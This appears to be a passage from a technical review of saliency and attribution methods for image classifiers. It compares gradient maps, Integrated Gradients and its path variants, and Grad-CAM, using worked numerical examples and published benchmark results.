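which compares class c with every other class and gives the most weight to the likeliest rivals. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) makes this the main reason to backpropagate from the softmax output instead of the score. The drawback is that the gradient fades when the network is confident. With two classes the factor in front of the difference is P_c(1 − P_c), which is 0.25 when they are tied and about two billionths when one score leads by 20. *GAUGE* (2026) uses the predicted class's score for this reason. Rescaling the map can bring back a faint pattern, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise left over from training can easily dominate gradients this small. For a confident prediction, the difference from the runner-up is usually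 the better choice, because it doesn't fade and still cancels the shift.

Even with the shift cancelled, a small change to the loss can greatly change its gradient. Srinivas and Fleuret also describe adding a tiny, rapid ripple, ε·sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but a derivative can change by 10. The classifiers with and without the ripple would be nearly identical, but their gradient maps could look nothing alike.

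Some test results favour the score. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests whether maps recover a trigger planted in the network, and selects scores for gradient-based methods and probabilities for class activation maps. It finds that the difference between the two outputs shrinks as the number of classes grows. But a planted trigger is designed to be evidence for a single class, so this benchmark probably reveals little about evidence that classes share, such as fur.

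A simple way to measure class separation is to compare the maps for two classes. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) compares Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class and a random other class, using a structural similarity index that is 1 for identical pictures. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the index averaged 0.003 on CIFAR-10 and 0.20 on a 50-class subset of ImageNet. The paper counts a low value as good, but two maps of unrelated noise would also score close to zero. The index can therefore detect a method that ignores the class, but it can't confirm that either map is right.

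### Why score gradients often look meaningful

If g can be anything, it is odd that score gradients so often fall on the object. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by reading the scores as a model of the images themselves. Suppose that exp(S_c(x)), divided by a constant, is the probability density of image x and class c occurring together. Bayes' rule then gives back the softmax as the probability of the class given the image. If all classes are equally common,

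∇S_c(x) = ∇ log p(x | c)

so the gradient of the cat score is the direction that makes the picture more typical of cats, according to the density model implicit in the classifier. Under this reading, g changes how likely the image is overall without changing how the classes compare. The gradient would look meaningful whenever this implicit model happens to resemble the real distribution of photographs.

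They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an 18-layer residual network. To make the implicit model more realistic they used score matching, a technique from statistics in which "score" means the gradient of a log-density. It pulls the model's gradient towards that of the data. The data's gradient is unknown, but integration by parts turns the average squared distance between the two into

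E[ trace(∇²S_c) + ½‖∇S_c‖² ] + constant

The trace is the sum of the second derivatives of the score. Lowering it puts real images at a peak of the score, and the second term keeps the gradient there small. Second derivatives take a lot of computation, so the trace was estimated from the average change in the score when faint noise was added to the image. A second network was trained to raise the trace instead, and a third was trained with only a penalty on the size of its gradients.

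Pictures were generated by gradient ascent on a class score to see what each network had learned about images. A separately trained classifier then predicted the class of each picture.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Generated pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Gradient-size penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Trace pushed up | 74.87% | 16.40% |

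The gradient maps followed a similar pattern. When Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest with the image's average value, the networks with score matching or the gradient penalty lost the least accuracy, and the network with the raised trace lost the most. Part of this difference could arise because a smoother network may withstand any deletion better. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace for the same ordinary network. The maps from the two smoother networks were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels it didn't need.

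These experiments show that making the implicit model more realistic improves the maps, but they are less convincing about ordinary networks. The ordinary network assigned a higher density to noisy images than to real ones, so its implicit model of photographs is unrealistic. The gradient penalty alone also produced better pictures than score matching, so smoothness may explain much of the effect. Srinivas and Fleuret do not explain why ordinary training would align the two distributions. It is also strange that an explanation works better when it comes from another network. Such a map probably shows where the useful content of a photograph tends to be, regardless of the classifier.

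They advise practitioners either to avoid score gradients or to use networks trained with one of the two regularisers. That seems stricter than the shift argument requires, because taking the difference between two scores removes g without retraining.

### DiffROAR and BlockMNIST

The choice of output can't guarantee that large derivatives fall on the evidence. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this directly with a measure they call DiffROAR. It adapts an earlier test that retrains networks after removing pixels, and it has four steps:

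1. Train a network and rank the pixel values of every image by the size of their derivatives.
2. Make one copy of the data that keeps only the top k% of values in each image, and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with zeros elsewhere.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy on the bottom copy from the accuracy on the top copy.

A positive DiffROAR score means that pixels with large derivatives are more useful for classification than pixels with small ones. Random rankings score zero on average. If a network reaches 60% accuracy from the top tenth of the pixels and 70% from the bottom tenth, DiffROAR is −10 points, so the map ranks the less useful pixels higher.

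Results for ordinary networks varied. For a small fully connected network, ranking pixels by gradient worked well on house numbers (SVHN) but no better than a random ranking on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). For residual networks on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever k was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest derivatives were less useful for classification than those with the smallest.

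Networks with adversarial training had positive DiffROAR values throughout. Adversarial training alters each image slightly, in the way that most increases the loss, and teaches the network to classify the altered image correctly. Allowing larger alterations during training increased DiffROAR on all four datasets.

The shift argument does not explain the failures that Shah and colleagues found. They took their gradients from the predicted class's score, but they got the same results with gradients of the loss, which no shift can change.

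DiffROAR relies on a retrained network, so it shows which pixels are useful but not which ones the original network used. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset where they could know which part of an image a network used. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains the same pattern of lines in every image. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the line pattern hardly ever changed a prediction.

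The ordinary networks' gradients still marked both blocks, while the adversarially trained networks' gradients marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues suspected that evidence from other images was leaking into the map, since the digit could have been in either place, and they call this feature leakage. In a second version of the data, the digit was always on top, and the ordinary networks' gradients marked it and left the lower block nearly blank.

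They also proved a result for a simplified case in which each image is a row of d blocks. One of the first d/2 blocks holds the signal, and the rest contain only noise. A network with one hidden layer of unlimited width can separate the classes with the largest possible margin and still have a loss gradient that is equally large on all of the first d/2 blocks, whichever one holds the signal, and zero on the others. They did not prove that training would find such a classifier, but in an experiment with ten blocks and a hidden layer of 10,000 units, ordinary training did produce equal gradients on the five possible positions. Adversarial training produced gradients that highlighted the correct one.

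The leaked gradient is calculated correctly. Drawing a faint stroke of a digit over the line pattern might well change the score, even though removing the pattern changes almost nothing. Here again, the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which can differ from the effect of a removal.

More elaborate maps don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients to a network with 99.17% accuracy on the same kind of image and also finds substantial leakage into the uninformative block. Editing the network using a single cleaned image reduced the leakage without lowering accuracy, which suggests that leakage depends partly on the network, not only on the map.

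### Why robust networks have readable gradients

Adversarially trained networks have gradients that look much more like the object than those of ordinary networks. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju attribute this to the directions in which a network is robust in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023). They treat real photographs, which fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values, as points on a curved surface called the data manifold. A small change to a photograph can lie along this surface, producing another plausible photograph, or at right angles to it.

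If the two neighbouring pixels from the earlier example, with derivatives of 5 and −4.8, are equal in every real image, then the part of the gradient along the surface is (0.1, 0.1) and the part off it is (4.9, −4.9). Almost all of the gradient therefore describes changes that never occur in real images, and a viewer sees speckle. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, a network is relatively insensitive to changes off the surface exactly when its gradients lie mostly along it.

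The best possible classifier would know the true distribution of every class. Its gradients would lie on the part of the data manifold that carries information about the class. If the background is independent of the label, this classifier would have no gradient there.

In practice, robust training pushes down sensitivity in all directions alike, so it is not obvious why networks end up robust mainly off the surface where the data lie. Srinivas and colleagues explain this with a penalty on gradient size. The penalty can shrink gradients only so far along the surface, because the network needs some sensitivity there to tell classes apart. That limit doesn't apply off the surface, where there is no data to classify.

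In tests with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, they estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They measured readability by comparing each gradient with that of a diffusion model, which generates images. As they strengthened the robustness term, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity to changes along it stayed about constant. Their gradients came to resemble the diffusion model's. Past a certain point, strengthening the term further also made the networks insensitive to real differences between images. Accuracy then dropped sharply, and the gradients became less readable again.

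The explanation is plausible, but it comes without a rigorous proof that robust training must behave this way. It also gives little reason to expect useful maps for datasets where the background carries class information. The best possible classifier for such a dataset would have gradients over the whole image, and a map that covers everything is little help to a reader.

Later work also finds that robust networks have more readable gradients. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports more focused maps from networks designed so that their output cannot change faster than their input. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attempts to reconstruct people's faces from recognition networks, and shows that the gradients of adversarially trained networks trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

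However, readable gradients don't necessarily separate classes better. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 rely more than ordinary ones on features that several classes share. A map of one class's score may therefore highlight more shared features, such as fur, which is evidence for both cat and dog.

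Adversarial training doesn't remove the shift either. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites the shift argument as a reason to use robust classifiers, on the ground that their gradients resist arbitrary manipulation. This doesn't follow for class scores, because the attack used in training depends on the gradient of the loss, and adding g to every score leaves that gradient unchanged. A robust network can therefore have any g that an ordinary one can, and comparing classes in a robust softmax network still requires a difference of scores or a probability.

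## Integrated Gradients

A gradient map leaves the ears of the four-cell image blank because they have already passed the cap, though in a darker copy of the image their derivatives would be 2. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) turned this observation into a method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives over a series of images that leads from a baseline to the actual image, then multiplies each average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value:

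IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S_c(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dα

Here x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. If the baseline is black, the image at α = 0.3 is the photograph at 30% brightness. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

1. Choose the class, the output and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for photographs, which has problems of its own.
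2. Make the m images x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k from 1 to m.
3. Run each one forward and backward through the network and keep the derivatives.
4. Average the derivatives for each pixel value and multiply by x_i − x′_i.
5. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with S_c(x) − S_c(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues draw the map by combining the attributions for the three colour values at each pixel, then multiplying the photograph by the result. As with gradient times input, this puts the photograph's edges into the map, so it's safer to display the attributions alone.

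"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses the example of a network with one input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so a gradient map would give the only input no importance. Integrated gradients averages the derivative along the path from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

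The ears work the same way. With a black baseline, every cell has the value α at point α on the path, so the ears sum to 2α and reach the cap at α = 0.5. The score's derivative with respect to each ear is 2 before that point and 0 after it, so it averages 1 over the path. The derivative is always 1 for the fur and 0 for the snout. The map for the cat score is therefore (1, 1, 1, 0), which sums to 3, the difference between the scores of the image and the black baseline.

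### The number of steps and the sum check

Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the true change. They needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network, which they describe as highly nonlinear. With a single step, the sum contains only the derivative at the image itself, so for a baseline of zero the method reduces to gradient times input, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

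The four-cell example shows what too few steps do. With five steps, α takes the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and only the first two fall where the ears still matter. Each ear gets 2 × 2/5 = 0.8, and the total is 2.6 instead of 3, a gap of 13%. With 25 steps each ear gets 0.96 and the gap is below 3%. (Taking the derivative at the middle of each interval instead of its end would give exactly (1, 1, 1, 0) with four steps.)

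If the gap shrinks as m grows, it is an approximation error, and using more steps will reduce it. If the gap stays the same, the set-up is probably wrong. The code may differentiate the score but compare the total with a change in probability, or it may leave out the baseline's output. The second mistake is easy to make because a black image's probability for the chosen class is usually near zero, but its score can be any number.

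Passing the check is much weaker evidence than failing it. The maps (3, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3) also sum to 3, and errors at different pixels can cancel. The check also can't detect a shift added equally to every class score, which softmax training doesn't constrain. For example, adding 10·x2 to both class scores changes the cat map to (1, 11, 1, 0), which sums to the new score of 13.

### The axioms

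Sundararajan and colleagues argued from axioms because they distrusted the available tests. Deleting the top-ranked pixels can lower the score simply because the network has never seen such an image. Measuring how much of the map falls on the object penalises a network that correctly uses context, such as the leaf under a butterfly. They found no experiment that could distinguish the model's errors from the attribution method's, so they listed properties that any attribution method should have.

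| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the image and the baseline differ in one input and the outputs differ, that input gets a non-zero attribution | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from 0 to 2: Integrated Gradients gives 1, the gradient gives 0 |
| Sensitivity (b), or dummy | An input that never affects the output gets zero | The snout gets 0 for the cat score |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every image get the same map | Both ways of computing the cap on the ears give (1, 1, 1, 0) |
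| Completeness | The attributions sum to the change in output from the baseline | 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
| Linearity | The map of a weighted sum of outputs is the same weighted sum of their maps | Cat minus dog: (1, 1, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 2) = (1, 1, 0, −2) |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable inputs with equal values, and equal baseline values, get equal attributions | Each ear gets 1 |

The linearity example is useful for explaining why a softmax network ranked one class above another. The plain gradient of the cat score minus the dog score was (0, 0, 0, −2), which left out the ears. Integrated Gradients restores the ears, and the subtraction still cancels the fur and any shift common to both scores, so a single map deals with both saturation and the shift.

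Several popular methods violate implementation invariance. Guided backpropagation gave different maps for two networks that compute the same cat score. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation also violates it, as does DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. These two methods replace derivatives with ratios of larger changes and pass the ratios back layer by layer. The chain rule guarantees that derivatives combine to the same result however the layers compute the function, but it does not generally hold for such ratios.

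### The uniqueness claim and its repair

A straight line is one of many routes from the baseline to the image, and each route defines a path method. Every path method passes the sum check because the total depends only on the two end points, but the route determines how that total is divided among the pixels. For example, if the first ear rises to 1 before the second ear starts to rise, the first reaches the cap alone and the map becomes (2, 0, 1, 0).

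Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the straight-line path in two steps. They first cite a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing, which they take to show that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They then offer a proof that only the straight path preserves symmetry.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges that averaging over several paths can also satisfy all of these axioms. The Shapley-Shubik method does this by switching the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averaging each input's effect over every possible order. For example, consider min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line, the inputs are α and 3α, so x1 is always the smaller one and Integrated Gradients gives it all the credit, for attributions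 of (1, 0). Under Shapley-Shubik, switching on either input alone leaves the minimum at 0, so whichever input comes second gets the full 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so the attributions are (1/2, 1/2).

When two inputs are both necessary, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the one that limits the output, while Shapley-Shubik splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective", which seems right. Their practical argument against Shapley-Shubik is stronger, because evaluating even one ordering of 10,000 inputs takes 10,000 calls to the network.

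Later work found gaps in both steps of the uniqueness argument. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) review the current state of the argument in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. They report that their 2022 paper with Tianjian Huang gave counterexamples to the first step, which fails because theorems about cost sharing do not carry over directly to neural networks. A 2021 paper by Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas gave counterexamples to the second step. The symmetry axiom applies only to inputs that have the same value as each other in the image and also in the baseline, so a method can follow the straight line in those cases and a curved path in all others.

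The symmetry axiom does not constrain attributions in the min example, because the two inputs, 1 and 3, differ. A method could raise x1 first and x2 second, give all the credit to x2, and still satisfy the axiom.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close the first gap with the axiom of non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as the inputs move from the baseline towards the image, no input may get a negative attribution. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are averages over paths on which no input reverses direction. For the second gap they use affine scale invariance, which requires that changing an input's units leaves the map unchanged. Measuring x2 in units three times as large turns the point (1, 3) into (1, 1). Symmetry requires a straight path to (1, 1), so the path to (1, 3) must be straight too.

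Their other three characterisations do not assume a path, so Sarpong and Commey's claim that every characterisation fixes the path in advance is too strong. One replaces symmetry with proportionality, which requires each input's credit to be proportional to its size if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs. Suppose the ears have the values 1 and 0.5. Integrated Gradients divides their 2 points in proportion to their brightness, as 4/3 and 2/3, while Shapley-Shubik divides them as 3/2 and 1/2. Another characterisation starts from products of powers. For x1¹⁰⁰·x2, Integrated Gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101 and x2 1/101, while Shapley-Shubik gives each input half.

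These theorems correct the mathematics, but relying on them means accepting the extra axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for investors than for machine learning. It is unclear why an ear that is twice as bright should get twice the credit. They also think it unlikely that there is one best attribution method.

### What the axioms guarantee about a picture

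The axioms describe how the attributions relate to the function the network computes. Implementation invariance guarantees that a bright region doesn't depend on how the network implements that function, a guarantee that guided backpropagation lacks. The other guarantees are weaker in practice. Sensitivity (b) applies only to inputs that never affect the output, and a trained network probably depends at least slightly on almost every pixel. Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, and a 224 × 224 RGB image has 150,528 of them.

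In *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, Murphy and Shrestha (2026) removed random groups of pixels from 1,000 ImageNet photographs and tested whether the attributions in each group predicted the change in a ResNet-50's score. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Integrated Gradients reached 0.02, and the best method in the comparison, which was their own, reached 0.08. The attributions in a map can therefore add up exactly to the difference in score between the baseline and the whole image, yet be almost useless for predicting how the score changes when part of the image is removed.

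The axioms also do not determine what a positive or negative region means. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions were concentrated on a few small lesions, positive around the edge and negative inside, and they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. Smilkov and colleagues' point about dark and bright balls suggests another possible explanation. If a lesion is darker than the tissue around it, brightening its interior would weaken the evidence, so the derivative there would be negative even if the network used the whole lesion.

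Impossibility theorems set further limits on complete and linear methods. In one technical exception, the integral does not exist. For max(x1, x2) on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs are equal at every point, so the function has no derivative with respect to either input anywhere on the path, though software will still return a number for each.

### Gradients collected far from the image

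Murphy and Shrestha describe an artefact, which they call a shadow, that satisfies all of Sundararajan and colleagues' axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that these axioms rule out artefacts of the attribution method itself. Using functions of two inputs, Murphy and Shrestha placed a small bump in the output and moved it around a circle centred on the baseline while they recorded the attribution at a fixed point. The attribution changed substantially when the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline to that point, even though the bump was always far from the point.

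A shadow can form without affecting the sum check. Suppose the line passes just beside the bump. The output rises and then falls by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. But the slope perpendicular to the line points towards the bump all the way past it, so one input accumulates positive credit and the other an equal amount of negative credit. Both credits remain in the map, although they cancel in the sum.

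*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) reports the same kind of sideways slope in real networks. The full gradient along the path was roughly ten or more times as large as the slope in the direction of the path. For one photograph, the output had almost stopped changing by α = 0.3, but the gradients remained large all the way to the image. Gradients at different steps were correlated, so they were less likely to cancel out over many steps than gradients in random directions.

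If the two neighbouring pixels with derivatives of 5 and −4.8 kept those derivatives along the whole path from black to white, Integrated Gradients would give them attributions of 5 and −4.8, even though together they would change the score by only 0.2.

Murphy and Shrestha also found that, averaged over 100 photographs, most of Integrated Gradients' attribution came from early in the path, when the image was still far from the photograph. They treat this as a weakness, but it is also how the method avoids saturation. In the four-cell example, all of the ears' credit comes from the first half of the path. However, a real network has had little or no training on nearly black photographs, so its derivatives there may be a poor guide to how it handles the finished photograph. Skipping the early part of the path would remove some noise, but also some of the ears' credit.

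### Other paths

Kapishnikov and colleagues designed Guided Integrated Gradients to avoid steep regions by using the network's derivatives to choose the path. At each step, the method takes the pixels that have not yet reached their final values and moves only the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives towards the image. In the four-cell example, it would change the snout first, then the fur, and then both ears together, which again gives (1, 1, 1, 0). Sarpong and Commey describe the path as following the steepest derivatives, which is the reverse of the published procedure.

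The route in Guided Integrated Gradients depends on the function, so the method loses some of the axioms' guarantees. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove completeness and symmetry but do not establish whether linearity holds. The cat score, the dog score and their difference can each have a different route, so subtracting the dog map from the cat map need not give the map of the difference. The method also has to compute its steps one after another, whereas Integrated Gradients can process all the images on its straight line at once.

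The paper compares the maps with human annotations of where the object is, measuring the chance that a random pixel on the object ranks above a random pixel off it. For an Inception v2 network on ImageNet, this was 0.655 for Integrated Gradients and 0.712 for the guided version. A plain edge detector, which doesn't use the network, reached 0.610, so neither method gained much over finding outlines. On 165 retina photographs, the guided version scored 0.619, against 0.833 for the original. Forcing its path to return to the straight line at 20 points, the paper's suggested default, raised its score to 0.863.

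Other researchers have also changed the path. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and sharpens it. Manifold Integrated Gradients uses a generative model to keep the intermediate images close to real ones. IG² uses a path with steeper gradients to avoid flat regions, which is almost the opposite of the guided approach. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) splits the difference between image and baseline into components by singular value decomposition. It then introduces the largest components, which usually hold the broad shapes, before the fine detail. This takes about 16% longer than using the straight line.

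The comparison of these methods used ImageNet, with a black baseline for most of them. The main score, where higher is better, is the network's average confidence as pixels are added in order of attribution, minus its average confidence as they are removed in the same order.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.138 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
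| Manifold Integrated Gradients | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| IG² | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

The choice of path clearly matters on this test, and even the straight line is a real improvement on a single gradient. Keeping the intermediate images realistic, as Manifold Integrated Gradients does, made almost no difference. This is surprising, because it should have helped if unrealistic images were the main source of noise. The generative model may have been too poor, or the steep gradients may also lie close to real photographs.

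The ranking is less certain than it appears in the table. On photographs of flowers with VGG16, plain Integrated Gradients scored 0.318, ahead of the blurred version at 0.312 and the guided version at 0.259. Kim and colleagues also tested their own method, and they state that their mathematical argument for the path does not show that the resulting map is faithful.

Murphy and Shrestha's method, Reveal-IG, replaces each image on the path with a distribution of noisy images, which narrows around the photograph along the path. Averaging the output over this distribution dilutes distant bumps, so the shadows become weaker and most of the attribution accumulates late in the path. The sign of the attributions improved most. When they ranked pixels by positive attribution only for ResNet-50, Reveal-IG scored 0.234 on a similar insertion and deletion test, against 0.104 for the guided version and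 0.076 for the straight line.

Computing a map takes about 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.165 seconds for ordinary Integrated Gradients with the same 50 steps. In the main experiments, some noise also remained at the end of the path. The attributions therefore add up to a change in the average score of noisy copies, and that average can differ from the network's score for the original photograph.

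## Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids much of the noise in pixel-level gradients by stopping the backward pass at a late layer. Each convolutional layer computes a stack of channel maps, which are small grids of activations. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern, and high activations in its grid show roughly where that pattern appears in the image. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to high-level content, such as parts of objects, and the fully connected layers after it discard information about position.

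### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou and colleagues had introduced shortly before for networks with a particular ending. In these networks, global average pooling reduces each channel map to its average, and a single linear layer combines the averages into class scores. Leaving out the constant term, the score is

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_ij A_ij^k

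Here A_ij^k is the activation of channel k at position (i, j), Z is the number of positions, and w_k^c is the weight of channel k for class c. Changing the order of the sums gives

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij (Σ_k w_k^c A_ij^k)

The expression in the large brackets gives one number per position, and these numbers form the CAM map. The class score is their average, so the map divides the score exactly among the positions.

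Many networks do not end this way. VGG-16 has several fully connected layers after its convolutions, so using CAM means replacing those layers and training the network again. The altered VGG-16 in Selvaraju and colleagues' comparison misclassified 33.40% of ImageNet photographs, against 30.38% for the original. Grad-CAM avoids the retraining by using gradients in place of the weights:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class score S_c, before the softmax.
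2. Run the backward pass from that score to the last convolutional layer, and keep the derivative for every activation.
3. Average the derivatives over all positions in each channel, which gives one weight per channel: α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_ij^k.
4. Multiply each channel map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Apply a ReLU, which sets negative totals to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation.

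The map before enlargement is therefore

L^c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

In a network that ends with the same layers as CAM, the derivative of the class score with respect to every activation in channel k is w_k^c/Z. The average of these derivatives is therefore also w_k^c/Z, so the Grad-CAM map is the CAM map scaled by 1/Z and passed through a ReLU.

### A worked example

Suppose the last layer has two channels on a 2-by-2 grid, one that responds to cats and one that responds to dogs. The cat channel has an activation of 4 in the top left corner, the dog channel has an activation of 4 in the bottom right, and all other activations are 0. The averaged gradients are (0.5, −0.25) for the cat score and (−0.25, 0.5) for the dog score. In the table, a slash separates the top row of the grid from the bottom row.

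| Class | Cat channel, weighted | Dog channel, weighted | Sum | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, −1 | 2, 0 / 0, −1 | 2, 0 / 0, 0 |
| Dog | −1, 0 / 0, 0 | 0, 0 / 0, 2 | −1, 0 / 0, 2 | 0, 0 / 0, 2 |

The maps for the two classes highlight opposite corners. Both classes use the same channel maps, so the two results differ only because of the weights. If the network pools its channels, the sums before the ReLU add up to the class score, which here is 2 − 1 = 1 for each class.

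Taking the gradient at a late layer can also avoid saturation. Suppose the four-cell classifier had a layer with an ear detector that computes min(1, x1 + x2), a fur detector and a snout detector. The cat score would be twice the ear detector's output plus the fur detector's output. The derivative of the score with respect to the ear detector is 2, although the derivative with respect to each ear is 0, so the ears get their full 2 points. The cap doesn't affect Grad-CAM's gradient because it comes before the layer where that gradient is taken, but a cap after that layer would still make the gradient for the ears zero. The map can't distinguish one ear from the other.

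Grad-CAM is still affected by the shift in class scores that softmax training leaves undetermined. In a pooled network, adding 1 to the dog channel's averaged gradient for both classes raises both scores by 4 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the cat weights become (0.5, 0.75), and the cat map becomes 2, 0 / 0, 3, which is brightest on the dog. Using the difference between the cat and dog scores cancels the shift here too, because the cat weights minus the dog weights are (0.75, −0.75) both before and after it.

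### The early evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to get finer detail. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the resulting Guided Grad-CAM map for the cat shows its stripes but not the dog. The fine lines are less reliable than the region, because guided backpropagation produces much the same outlines whichever class the user picks.

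They tested class separation by asking 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name the category a map depicted. The photographs came from PASCAL VOC 2007, and each had exactly two labelled categories. The study covered 90 image-category pairs and four kinds of map, with nine ratings for each map. Workers named the right category in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with DeconvNet and 44.44% with guided backpropagation.

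Workers guessing between two categories would be right half of the time, so the guided backpropagation maps did not help them, and the Guided Grad-CAM maps helped modestly. The study measures whether a person can recognise the class from the map. This differs from faithfulness, because a faithful map may mark the background if the classifier relies on it.

In a related study, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, for images that both networks had classified correctly. They rated which network was more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured VGG-16. The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation, an older method. Most of the preference for VGG-16 was therefore present with guided backpropagation alone.

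For localisation on ImageNet, Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of the map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. A prediction counts as correct only if both the class and the box are right.

| Method | Localisation error, one guess | Localisation error, five guesses | Classification error, one guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map, VGG-16 | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
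| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM, altered VGG-16 | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |

Among the photographs VGG-16 classified correctly, Grad-CAM located the object in about 62% and the gradient map located it in about 56%, even though the gradient method also used colour segmentation. CAM located the object in about 64% of the photographs its own network classified correctly, so its slightly higher error with one guess comes from worse classification.

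These figures are a poor measure of class separation. In one of the paper's variations, tested with a single crop per image, taking the absolute value of every derivative before averaging lowered the error from 59.65% to 58.19%. In the worked example, where derivatives are equal across each channel, absolute values would change the cat weights to (0.5, 0.25), and the cat map would highlight the dog as well. Such mistakes add little to the localisation error because, as Selvaraju and colleagues point out, most ImageNet photographs contain only one class.

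The Grad-CAM paper evaluates faithfulness by comparing attribution maps with occlusion maps, which show how the score changes when a patch covers each part of the image. Over 2,510 PASCAL images, the rank correlation with occlusion maps was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, where 1 would mean the same ranking of positions. Both correlations are low. The comparison also leaves out plain gradients, so it doesn't show how much of Grad-CAM's improvement over guided backpropagation comes from moving to a late layer.

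### When averaging misleads

Step 3 of the procedure averages the derivatives across positions, which loses information if they differ. Suppose a channel has two positions with activations (4, 1), and the score equals the activation at the second position. The derivatives are (0, 1), with an average of 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by 0.5 and gets (2, 0.5), so the map peaks at the first position, which has no effect on the score.

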